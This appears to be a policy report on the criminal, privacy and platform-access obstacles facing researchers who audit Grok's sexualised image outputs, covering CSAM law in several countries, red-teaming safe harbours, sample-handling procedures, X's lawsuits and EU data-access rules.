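Auditors studying Grok could hardly avoid the problem. In its first study, AI Forensics confirmed that about 0.15% of the images were sexualised pictures of young-looking people. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 78% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 20,000 is virtually certain to. Many of these pictures may be legal, but an auditor can't tell which without looking.

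Nobody seems to have prosecuted an auditor over the Grok images, and charges against a careful group would be surprising. But the law gives such a group little protection, so it would be relying mostly on prosecutors' good sense.

### The law in the United States

Section 2252A of the federal criminal code bans knowingly possessing "child pornography", the term federal statutes still use, or knowingly accessing it with intent to view it. An auditor can therefore break the law by looking at a picture on X without saving it. The definition covers pictures made by abusing a real child, computer-generated pictures indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct. Section 1466A separately bans obscene pictures of child sexual abuse, including cartoons, even if the child does not exist.

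Federal law defines "sexually explicit conduct" to include a "lascivious exhibition" of the genital area. An ordinary bikini picture usually falls outside that definition, so many of the sexualised images of children in the Grok counts were probably not illegal under it. Auditors can't rely on this, because courts have upheld convictions over pictures of clothed children.

The First Amendment also limits the bans. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, examines how they apply to AI in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024). A summary of that paper, *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024), explains that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM as speech but does not protect fake pornographic pictures of real teenage girls. Grok's users often started from photographs of real people, so this protection would be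 of little help to someone auditing Grok.

Federal law has one narrow defence for people who possessed fewer than three images. They must have acted promptly and in good faith, either taking reasonable steps to destroy the images or reporting them to a law enforcement agency and giving it access. They must also not have kept a copy or let anyone else see the images.

Most auditors would not meet the conditions for this defence. AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate each found far more than two sexualised images of young people, although not all of them were necessarily illegal. An auditor who showed even one image to a colleague to confirm someone's age would lose the defence. The defence also applies only to possession, and prosecutors can instead charge a person who downloaded an image with receiving it, which carries a minimum sentence of five years.

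Federal law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has no general exemption for research or journalism. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a reporter who had traded such images online and said it was for a story. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national reporting line, is the only group the federal government authorises to handle CSAM. Even Thorn, a non-profit that builds software to detect CSAM, depends on authorised partners to store and review the images. When its models perform badly, its engineers have to wait for those partners' feedback.

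### The law in Britain

In England and Wales, the main offences are in the Protection of Children Act 1978, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have close equivalents. The Act, as quoted in a judgment on Crimeline, a legal website (2018), makes it a crime to take, make, distribute or show an "indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child". A child is anyone under 18. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph. The UK Government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that this includes AI images. Less realistic pictures, such as manga, may fall under a separate ban on "prohibited images", described in Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance.

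English juries decide what is indecent by ordinary standards of propriety. This is a lower threshold than the American one, so a sample that is legal in New York could be illegal in London.

In English law, "making" an indecent image includes copying it. The law firm Brett Wilson's *'Making' Indecent Images* lists cases where courts applied the word to downloading a picture and to opening a website where indecent images appeared as automatic pop-ups. The offence requires intent, and in the pop-up case the question was whether the defendant had known that such images were likely to appear. It is unclear how a court would apply this to a random sample. Any single picture from @Grok was very unlikely to be illegal, but after 5 January 2026 an auditor who collected 20,000 of them could reasonably expect a few to be.

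This wide meaning matters because the most useful defence, having a "legitimate reason", applies to possessing, showing and distributing pictures but not to making them. An auditor with a good reason to possess a picture could still be charged with making it by downloading it. There is a defence to making, but the auditor must prove that the copy was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. That defence might well cover a copy made for the police, but probably not one made to estimate a percentage.

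Prosecutors have taken these rules literally. In a 2010 case reported by the Law Gazette, a judge ordered the Crown Prosecution Service to copy 240 images for the defence lawyers. It refused, saying that copying them would be a crime and that a possible legal defence did not justify committing it.

Courts can also be sceptical of people who say they were doing research. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a case about a university lecturer, the High Court accepted that research could be a legitimate reason for possession. But it distinguished a genuine researcher who has no alternative to holding the material from someone using research as a pretence. What a person does after finding an image also matters. In a judgment published by The National Archives, a woman said she had forwarded a video to warn others. The prosecution pointed out that she had sent it to three people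 without a warning and had not reported it to the police.

A memorandum between the CPS and the police sets out what prosecutors will consider when someone finds illegal images through their work. It is meant to keep fear of prosecution from deterring reports, and it offers some reassurance to people who report promptly. It guides prosecutors' discretion but does not give anyone immunity.

### Britain's authorised-testing scheme

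Britain has gone further than most countries towards making such testing legal. In November 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The risk applied to child-protection groups as well as AI companies. The Internet Watch Foundation, which welcomed the government's plan for a legal defence, warned that testers could commit an offence by creating criminal images inadvertently (IWF, 2025).

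The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a legal defence for people they have authorised. The defence could cover testing whether a system can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. The government had originally planned to limit the power to CSAM but widened it in November 2025 (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

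The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers do not appear to have made any by early December. For now, a British auditor who creates an illegal image in a test is in much the same legal position as before the Act.

Outside auditors may not gain much from the regulations either. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers. The Act doesn't exclude journalists or academics, but each would need an authorisation, which ministers could make conditional or withdraw. The Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* adds that testers may have to pay fees and that breaching the conditions could become a crime punishable by a fine.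 Strict conditions make sense for material this harmful, but a newspaper might reasonably hesitate to ask a minister's permission for an investigation that could embarrass the government.

It is also unclear whether the defence could cover an audit of public outputs. The Act refers to activities connected with "testing technology", including testing whether it may be used to create prohibited material. Prompting a generator clearly fits. Collecting pictures that other people requested might also fit, since they show what the generator can do. Ideally, the regulations would settle this.

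Auditors who download models face a further risk. A section of the Act that had not taken effect by August 2026 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess a program made or adapted for creating CSAM. It has defences for Ofcom, the security services and people investigating crime, but none for independent researchers. The testing defence could protect those researchers once it exists.

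### Germany's exception for professional duties

Section 184b of the German Criminal Code bans retrieving or possessing pornographic content showing children under 14 if it depicts a real or realistic event. This includes photorealistic AI images. The sentence is between three months and five years in prison.

The section exempts acts that serve only to fulfil state tasks, agreements with a competent public authority, or official or professional duties. A researcher whose job includes auditing AI might qualify under the last of these, but courts may read "duties" narrowly. In 2010, a court in Karlsruhe convicted Jörg Tauss, a former member of the German parliament who said he had been investigating how offenders traded images. A written agreement with a public authority would give an auditor a much stronger claim to the exemption. The exemption does not cover publication.

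*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) includes researchers who release a model, along with developers and company representatives, among those who could be liable when users generate CSAM. Their liability may depend on the type of image, how they moderate content and what they intended the model for.

### Why prompting is more dangerous than collecting

Auditors who collect public posts find pictures that other people have already requested, but asking a generator for a sexual picture of a child creates a new picture. If it is based on a photograph of a real child, the test makes that child a victim.

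A prompt requesting an illegal image is also strong evidence of intent, because the tester can't truthfully claim to have come across the image by chance, as someone who downloads 20,000 random pictures could. The tester may be liable even if the model refuses, because attempting these offences is generally a crime too. They could argue that they were hoping for a refusal, but relying on that defence would be risky.

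US federal law and English law both punish producing child sexual abuse images more severely than possessing them. Under US federal law, producing an obscene image of child sexual abuse carries at least five years in prison, while possession has no minimum for a first offence. The defence for possessing fewer than three images does not cover production. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, but let the production charge proceed. Prosecutors appealed against the dismissal. In England, the maximum sentence is ten years for making an image and five for possessing one.

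Tests that involve only adults carry much less legal risk if those adults consent. Britain's offences of creating or requesting a fake intimate image apply when the person shown does not consent. Reuters' reporters told Grok that the people in their photographs had not consented, but they were using photographs of themselves and one another, with consent.

Testers usually have to use lawful substitutes when they assess risks to children. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends testing lawful content and scenarios close to the illegal ones. (Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Thorn suggests, for example, that a model that can depict both children and nude adults should count as capable of combining the two.

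Preliminary tests offer some support for this idea. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that her team had filtered a model's training data to remove about 94% of the images of a concept such as children, and that the model could still draw a child wearing glasses.

But such a substitute mainly tests the model, and most people use the model through an app with its own filters. An app might block every request for CSAM even though its model could produce it. An outsider would have to make illegal requests to measure how often the filters fail. Public-output audits are therefore especially valuable here, because they can find failures that auditors could not lawfully provoke.

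### Proposals for an American safe harbour

Pfefferkorn mainly proposes that Congress pass a narrow safe harbour so that AI companies can test their own models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Honest testers have to stay within legal limits that malicious users ignore. Thorn's David Rust-Smith told Mithani that his organisation would do more testing if it knew which parts were legally risky.

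Mithani also describes several weaker options. Arkansas law has an exception for adversarial testing, but it doesn't protect testers from federal charges. The Department of Justice could publicly promise not to prosecute good-faith testers, as it did for computer security researchers in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order to the same effect. A later administration could withdraw either one. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would protect only those companies.

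The strongest objection to giving safety testers immunity is that offenders might pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would reduce abuse, but it would exclude the journalists and non-profit groups who audit a company without its permission. Congress could include some of them by licensing organisations with secure facilities and a record of work in child protection, but it would still make little sense to give every self-described auditor a right to generate CSAM.

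The Grok scandal gave the proposal more attention. On 12 January 2026, Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings in a New York Times article, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. An extract in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* argues that current law fails to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. In July, the Technology Coalition was still asking policymakers for a legal environment that permits robust testing.

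*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies voluntarily protect good-faith research that might break their usage rules. Such protection could remove the threat of a company lawsuit or a closed account, but a company can't waive criminal law.

### Handling a sample safely

A careful procedure reduces the number of illegal images that anyone saves or sees, and it gives the auditor evidence of good faith. However, no procedure makes an unfiltered sample completely safe.

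1. Before collecting anything, the auditors take legal advice in each country where they work, write down the purpose of the study and agree with a hotline on how to make reports.
2. They collect the text and web addresses of posts first, without saving the image files.
3. Software screens the images before anyone looks. It compares each image's hash with lists of known CSAM, then estimates whether the image is sexual and whether anyone in it looks young.
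4. The software sets aside anything suspicious and keeps no local copy. The auditors record the link, the time, the hash and the reason for the flag.
5. They promptly send the links to a hotline or the police and attach no files unless the authority asks for them. An American auditor who hopes to use the fewer-than-three defence must either take reasonable steps to destroy the images or report them to a law enforcement agency, so a report to a hotline alone may not be enough.
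6. They publish totals and descriptions, but no suspected images, no links to them and no prompts that others could reuse.
7. Reviewers look at only as many pictures as the study needs, as small, blurred or greyscale copies where possible. They work in short sessions, have access to counselling and can stop at any time.

Screening against hash lists misses almost everything a generator has just made, because the lists cover only images that someone has already found and classified. A classifier can flag new images, but it has to process each file, if only in temporary memory, and even a temporary copy may count as "making" an image under the term's broad meaning in English law.

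Auditors who use an outside company's classifier may have to send it every picture, and sending an illegal one could count as distribution. AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate both used models that run on their makers' servers. American service providers must also report apparent CSAM to NCMEC, which could lead to an investigation of the auditor. Running a classifier on the auditor's own computer avoids sending the image, but the auditor then has a copy, however briefly. It is probably better to screen images locally in temporary memory and send the outside classifier only those that pass.

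In an analysis of about 2,000 Grok conversations, AI Forensics found synthetic images of people it described as "suspected of being minors". It reported the images to French regulators and the hotline Point de Contact in January 2026, and left the legal classification to organisations qualified to make it. Other groups can use a hotline in the same way, but they can't copy the whole procedure because AI Forensics did not publish how it had stored or screened the conversations.

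In Britain, auditors can report to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). Its *Our MOU, the law and assessing content* explains that the memorandum between prosecutors and police recognises the IWF as a relevant authority for receiving and assessing reports. AI companies that report to NCMEC can use a Technology Coalition template to make clear that an image came from a test and has no ordinary suspect or victim. Outside auditors could help by giving the same context, because otherwise investigators may waste time looking for an offender.

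Auditors should never share suspected CSAM on the platform itself, because new Ofcom rules would require platforms to permanently ban adults who share it. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They may include an exception for people who promptly report unwanted images (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*), but an auditor who forwarded one to a colleague might not qualify.

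### Privacy duties towards victims

Most of the people in a sample like Grok's are adults, and their pictures raise privacy questions even when possession is legal. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, a picture of an identifiable person is personal data. An altered picture still relates to the real person, so the auditor's duties apply to it too.

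Data about someone's sex life gets extra protection. Lawyers could argue about whether a fake nude reveals anything about a person's sex life, but auditors should treat it as though it does. They can't rely on the exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves, because a woman who posted a holiday photograph did not publish the undressed version that Grok generated.

Researchers can often use another exception, for scientific research, if they have a basis in EU or national law and apply safeguards. They should collect no more than they need, replace names with codes, restrict access and set a date for deletion. Projects on this scale will usually need a written assessment of the risks to the people in the data. EU countries must make separate allowances for journalism, but these vary, so a newspaper and a university could have different duties when doing the same count.

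Organisations that obtain personal data indirectly must normally tell the people concerned, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as is usually the case with thousands of strangers. Trying to identify them with facial recognition would invade their privacy further.

The people who requested the pictures also have data protection rights. A public post that asks Grok to undress someone may be evidence of a crime, and the GDPR restricts who can process data about criminal offences. British law explicitly includes alleged offences in this restriction. Auditors should therefore separate account names from requests early and avoid publishing lists of supposed offenders.

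If a victim asks an auditor to delete a picture of her, the auditor should almost always agree, even where a research exception would let the auditor refuse. Removing one picture from a sample of 20,000 changes a percentage by at most about 0.005 points.

### What other researchers can still check

These precautions make an audit harder to verify. Scientists normally publish their data so others can repeat the analysis. An auditor of sexualised images can't publish the pictures, and usually shouldn't publish a list of links either, because the list would lead people to the abuse.

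Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) removed direct links to sexual datasets and code from *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, their study of the technology behind fake intimate images, but offer the sources to those who ask. Sharing on request works for links to lawful material if researchers check who is asking, but not for suspected CSAM, which they may not be allowed to share with anyone except the authorities.

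Links also stop working. A week after the Center for Countering Digital Hate's study period ended, another group with the Center's full list of links could have rechecked fewer than a third of the sexualised images of children. Two people can use a hash to confirm that they have the same file, but nobody can reconstruct a deleted picture from the hash to judge the age of the person shown.

The least certain figures are also the hardest for others to check. Anyone can take a fresh sample of Grok's pictures and test whether roughly half show people in minimal attire, but whether 30 or 101 images showed children depends on individual judgements about pictures that few people may lawfully examine.

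Auditors can make up for some of this. They can publish their code, category definitions and total counts, and have two trained reviewers label the permitted images independently. They should also report how many images the software removed before anyone looked, because leaving those out could understate the share of illegal images. For example, if reviewers confirm 30 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000 and the software has removed another 60 unseen, the true share in the sample is between 0.15% and 0.45%, assuming the reviewers' judgements are right and the software missed nothing.

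A hotline could provide the best independent check. If an auditor refers 50 images and the hotline's analysts confirm that 40 are illegal, the auditor can publish that result without anyone else seeing the pictures. The result would show how reliable the auditor's flags were, but not how many illegal images the auditor had missed. Hotlines have many urgent reports to handle, so auditors would need to arrange this in advance and probably help pay for it.

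## How do companies and governments hinder outside audits?

Even auditors who break no criminal law depend on companies and governments that may not want the audit. Companies have refused them data, closed their accounts and sued them. The US government has declared that the head of one group that measured Grok's output is deportable. X is involved in most of the best-documented cases. Courts and regulators have mostly ruled against X so far, but these cases take years, and auditors have to work without the data in the meantime.

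### Refused requests for data

In June 2025, AlgorithmWatch asked X for data under Article 40(12) of the DSA for its work on detecting nudify apps. X replied that the group had not shown that this work was linked to any systemic risk listed in the law. That reason is weak, because the list includes gender-based violence and people mostly use nudify apps to make fake nude images of women.

X had probably not considered the request individually. Marsh notes that the DSA Data Access Collaboratory, a project that tracks such requests, had found identical text in many other refusals. AlgorithmWatch complained through X's online form in July and later emailed staff, but nobody answered.

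Other companies responded differently to the same project. Apple and Google provided their app store data, and AlgorithmWatch's first tests suggested that the most blatant nudify apps were hard to find in those stores. Meta offered data through an official tool with burdensome rules, some of which made it difficult for researchers to report the harmful content they found. This is only one group's experience, but it suggests that a large company can comply with Article 40(12) if it wants to.

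### Paid and closed data interfaces

Twitter, as X was then called, gave academics free access to its API until 2023. Under Musk it introduced paid plans, including one at $100 a month for reading 10,000 posts and another at $5,000 a month for a million. On the larger plan, reading all 4.4 million image posts Grok made in nine days would have taken five months and cost $25,000.

Most auditors of Grok avoided this cost by sampling, but the Centre for Information Resilience still had to search by keyword because of the API's limits.

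Companies can also limit who may use their free tools. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many newsrooms had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open to academic and non-profit researchers, so most commercial newsrooms can't use it.

The companies' main reasons for restricting scraping are the burden it puts on their services and the privacy of their users. When Twitter limited how many posts people could read in July 2023, Musk blamed hundreds of organisations for scraping so aggressively that the service suffered. Privacy is a serious concern because Clearview AI built a face-recognition tool from billions of photographs scraped from the web, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app.

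But neither reason justifies shutting out auditors altogether. Limiting download speeds would protect the servers, and requiring auditors to meet security conditions would protect users. Charging for access to posts does little for privacy, since an analytics company that pays receives the same posts.

### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

Before the Center for Countering Digital Hate measured Grok's output, it published reports on hate speech and disinformation that X had left online. X sued the center in federal court in California in July 2023, accusing it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

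X's main claims were that the Center had scraped posts in breach of X's terms of service, and that it had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, by using another organisation's login to a service for analysing posts. X also claimed that the Center had led others to break their contracts, and it wanted compensation for the advertising revenue it said it had lost.

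X did not sue for defamation. To win, it would have had to show that the Center published false statements with "actual malice", meaning that the Center knew they were false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's case against the Center on 25 March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He reasoned that any advertisers who left did so because of what the Center had published, so X was seeking compensation for criticism. According to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that supported the Center in court, Breyer held that X couldn't use an anti-scraping term to avoid the high standard for defamation. The hacking claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technical loss the CFAA covers.

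Breyer's dismissal did not give researchers a right to scrape. A platform could avoid X's mistake by suing only for the cost of the scraping itself, which would usually be small. In November 2024, X introduced terms that set damages in advance, at $15,000 for every million posts viewed or collected in a day in breach of its rules. Someone who scraped all of Grok's 4.4 million image posts in one day would owe at least $60,000, and X might not have to prove any harm. None of the samples used in the Grok counts came near a million posts, so this term is mainly a risk for people who want a complete count.

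X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), the civil-liberties groups ACLU, EFF and Knight Institute asked the court to go further than Breyer had. California courts can refuse to enforce a contract if public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The groups argued that this rule should protect journalists and researchers who scrape public posts in the public interest, because the scraping is inseparable from the speech it makes possible.

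That rule would help auditors much more than a decision about damages, but it would be harder to apply because judges would have to distinguish public-interest researchers from data brokers who describe themselves the same way.

The appeal judges seemed sceptical of X's case at a hearing that apparently took place on 30 September 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

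X has lost other scraping cases. Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) covered one that failed partly on copyright grounds. X does not own the copyright in its users' posts, and the judge would not let it use its terms of service to gain similar control over them.

A critic who wins in California may still be sued elsewhere. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had stopped X from suing the watchdog Media Matters in Ireland over an allegedly defamatory article. The judges thought Media Matters had waited too long before trying to move the dispute to California (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). They did not rule on whether the article was accurate. The cost of defending a case in a second country may be enough to deter a small non-profit.

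### What anti-hacking law covers

Auditors have particular reason to worry about the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) because breaking it can be a crime. The law bans intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A company that sues under it must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but LinkedIn won on its contract claim later that year. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is also of limited use to someone auditing Grok on X, because X generally shows replies and search results only to logged-in users, and Grok posted most of its pictures as replies.

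On 4 August 2026, the same court ruled on a different kind of access in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes an AI agent that can shop on Amazon for a customer, using the customer's password-protected account. Amazon had obtained an order blocking the agent, and the Ninth Circuit cancelled it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judges held that it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers. The agent took screenshots on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity, which returned instructions, so Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

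For now, under the ruling, a company that supplies such a tool probably does not break the CFAA when the user's computer communicates with the platform. This could help audits in which volunteers install software that records what a platform shows them. It is little help to an auditor whose own server downloads thousands of posts, because that server communicates directly with the platform. An auditor who used an AI agent to collect posts would be the user, and so would be responsible for the access.

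The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and they left open claims based on contract and other areas of law. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes a footnote in which the judges say that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Contract law therefore remains the greater risk for most people who scrape public posts.

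### Blocked accounts

A company can stop an audit by closing the auditor's account. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, New York University researchers studying misinformation and political advertising. Volunteers had installed the researchers' browser extension, which copied the advertisements they saw.

Facebook said its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, required it to act to protect privacy. But an official at the regulator replied that the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

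Account bans especially disrupt prompt tests, because auditors need an account to send requests. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he published pictures showing that its generator could produce near-copies of film stills. Auditors can open new accounts, but this may break the rules. Common Sense Media's testers gave a false age on some of their Grok accounts, which may also break the rules.

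Companies that run image generators need to block people who repeatedly request abusive images, and their software may not be able to tell these people from testers. An automatic suspension after fifty sexual prompts is therefore weak evidence that a company is targeting auditors. A ban is much more suspicious if it comes after an auditor publishes criticism.

### Safety fixes that reduce what outsiders can see

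Some measures that protect victims also hinder auditors. X should delete sexualised images of children as quickly as possible, but every deletion removes evidence. After Wired asked about sexual deepfakes on Grok.com, the material disappeared. This was good for the women shown, but other researchers could no longer check Wired's findings.

Companies can delete pictures without hiding the scale of the problem if they publish how many they removed, when and for what reason. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to submit an explanation of each moderation decision to a public database, but an entry does not include the picture, so outsiders can't check whether the platform categorized it correctly.

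Moving image generation from a public feed to a private app is harder to judge because it can reduce harm while hindering audits. When X restricted the @Grok account in January 2026, people could still make images on Grok's website and in its app. If someone alters a woman's photograph there, she is less likely to find the result under her own post, and fewer strangers will see it. But auditors can no longer count the images made there or see who requested them.

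Nothing shows that X made the change to escape audits. It was under intense pressure to stop the public abuse, and a company trying only to reduce embarrassment might have done the same. Publishing how many image requests the private app received and refused would have been a good way to show that safety was the aim.

Lawsuits and bans on particular critics are easier to classify as obstruction, because they do nothing to make the images safer. General bans on scraping fall in between, because they restrict spammers and data brokers as well as auditors. But a company that refuses any exception for research has chosen to exclude auditors.

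### Who can use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act?

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two kinds of access, but only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 40(12), the route AlgorithmWatch tried, covers data that is "publicly accessible" on the service, including public posts and, where technically possible, data in real time. Applicants don't need to work at a university, and the article explicitly includes people at non-profit organisations. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, be able to protect personal data, and need the data for a study of systemic risks in the EU. A commercial newspaper could struggle to meet the independence condition.

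The other route, Article 40(4), can give approved researchers data that the public can't see. Researchers must belong to a research organisation and apply through a national regulator, which for X is usually Ireland's. If a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, the platform can ask for changes to it. In principle, researchers could use this route to ask how often the @Grok account refused to make an image, which no outside auditor of Grok has been able to measure.

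Whether a chatbot's own app is covered depends on its designation. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that answers users' queries, including by searching the web. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, the three new designations brought the total to 28 services, and the new ones have until January 2027 to comply.

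Grok's website and app were not among the three. X's own designation covers pictures that Grok posts on X, so an auditor can request those as public data, but cannot get pictures that users make privately on Grok.com.

Even for ChatGPT, the designation may not help image auditors much. Private conversations are not public data, although researchers could argue that conversations with a public link are. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that many such questions will be answered only as the Commission begins supervising the service.

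### The €120 million fine

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Denying researchers access to public data was one of three breaches. The others were a misleading "blue checkmark" for paying users and an inadequate archive of advertisements.

The European Commission's finding against X on data access covers scraping as well as formal requests. According to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the Commission objected to X's terms because they barred researchers from collecting public information independently. It also found that X's application process created unnecessary hurdles. The Commission thus decided that X had breached EU law by using the same kind of term it had tried to enforce against the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California.

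The European Commission's fine did not immediately open X's data to researchers. X had 90 working days to deal with the breaches on data access and advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The surge of Grok images began just over three weeks after the decision, so auditors had to study it before X had made the required changes. Marsh welcomed the fine but thought it was a hesitant response to such long-running violations.

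On 15 July 2026, the Commission approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Approval shows only that the Commission considered the promised changes adequate. AlgorithmWatch could test whether X has changed by resubmitting its June 2025 request.

X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and on 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X's case. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a department official accusing the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". Since X has an Irish subsidiary and millions of European users, the objection presumably concerns the American companies in the same group. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right"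 to make laws protecting its citizens and plenty of evidence for its decision.

If the court annuls the finding on data access, researchers will lose their best precedent for scraping X in Europe. If it annuls only part of the fine, or does so for a procedural reason, the Commission's reading of Article 40(12) could survive.

### US government action against researchers

American pressure on researchers began well before the Grok audits. In 2023, a House committee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, arguing that its work on disinformation amounted to censorship. The observatory later found CSAM in a dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) that the observatory lost its funding and leadership under pressure from investigations and lawsuits,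 and eventually wound down.

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who "censor Americans". The State Department first used the policy against Brazilian judges. That December, it told consular officers in an internal cable to scrutinize visa applicants who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety, and to try to find them ineligible. The category is broad enough to include people who work to stop image generators from producing abusive images.

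The court traced the next step to the EU's fine, which Rubio called an attack on the American people. A State Department official then recommended declaring two permanent US residents deportable, and on 19 December Rubio did so for one of them, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's chief executive, Imran Ahmed. Ahmed is British and lives in Washington. Four days later, Rubio barred Ahmed and four other people from the country:

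- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk about penalties under EU law
- Clare Melford, who leads the Global Disinformation Index, a group that rated news sites for the risk of disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German non-profit that helps victims of online abuse

Rubio acted before the surge of Grok images, so he was not responding to the Center's count. The Center published that count a few weeks later, while its chief executive still faced deportation.

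The government's reason was that the five had led "organized efforts to coerce American platforms" into suppressing opinions the five disliked. The Center campaigns as well as doing research, and it has urged advertisers to pressure platforms. But trying to persuade an advertiser is lawful speech in the United States. Immigration law generally bars deporting foreigners for such speech, unless the secretary of state personally decides that a compelling foreign-policy interest is at stake.

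Two court cases followed. In the broader one, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, challenged the policy itself. It told the court that it had suspended its events in the United States and that some members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or made plans to leave the country. These accounts come from the coalition and its members, but such reactions are to be expected from people whose right to stay is in doubt.

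The government argued that the coalition had suffered no injury that would entitle it to sue, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026). The court disagreed, and on 14 July 2026 it suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that the policy probably violated the First Amendment by penalising people for their viewpoint. The coalition then asked the judge to clarify what the order covered. The judge partly granted the request and called for further arguments, according to Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

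Ahmed's own case was less successful. A judge in New York blocked his detention the day after he sued, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025). On 8 September 2026, another judge there, Loretta Preska, dismissed the case. Singh and Raymond (2026) report in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* that she thought he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them. She kept the protection against detention in place for five business days so that he could appeal.

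Preska also noted the irony of the government invoking free speech to deport someone for advocacy. The Center asked her to extend the protection (Sarah K, 2026, *We will not be silenced*). She dismissed the case without deciding whether deporting him would be constitutional, which showed that a researcher with a strong free-speech argument may still not get a court to hear it in time.

### Proposals for a research safe harbour

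A safe harbour for outside audits would protect auditors who follow agreed rules from lawsuits and bans. The Knight Institute wants Congress to create one for research that serves the public interest and protects privacy. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a Senate bill, would have protected researchers who scrape public information under privacy safeguards. Neither proposal appears to have become law.

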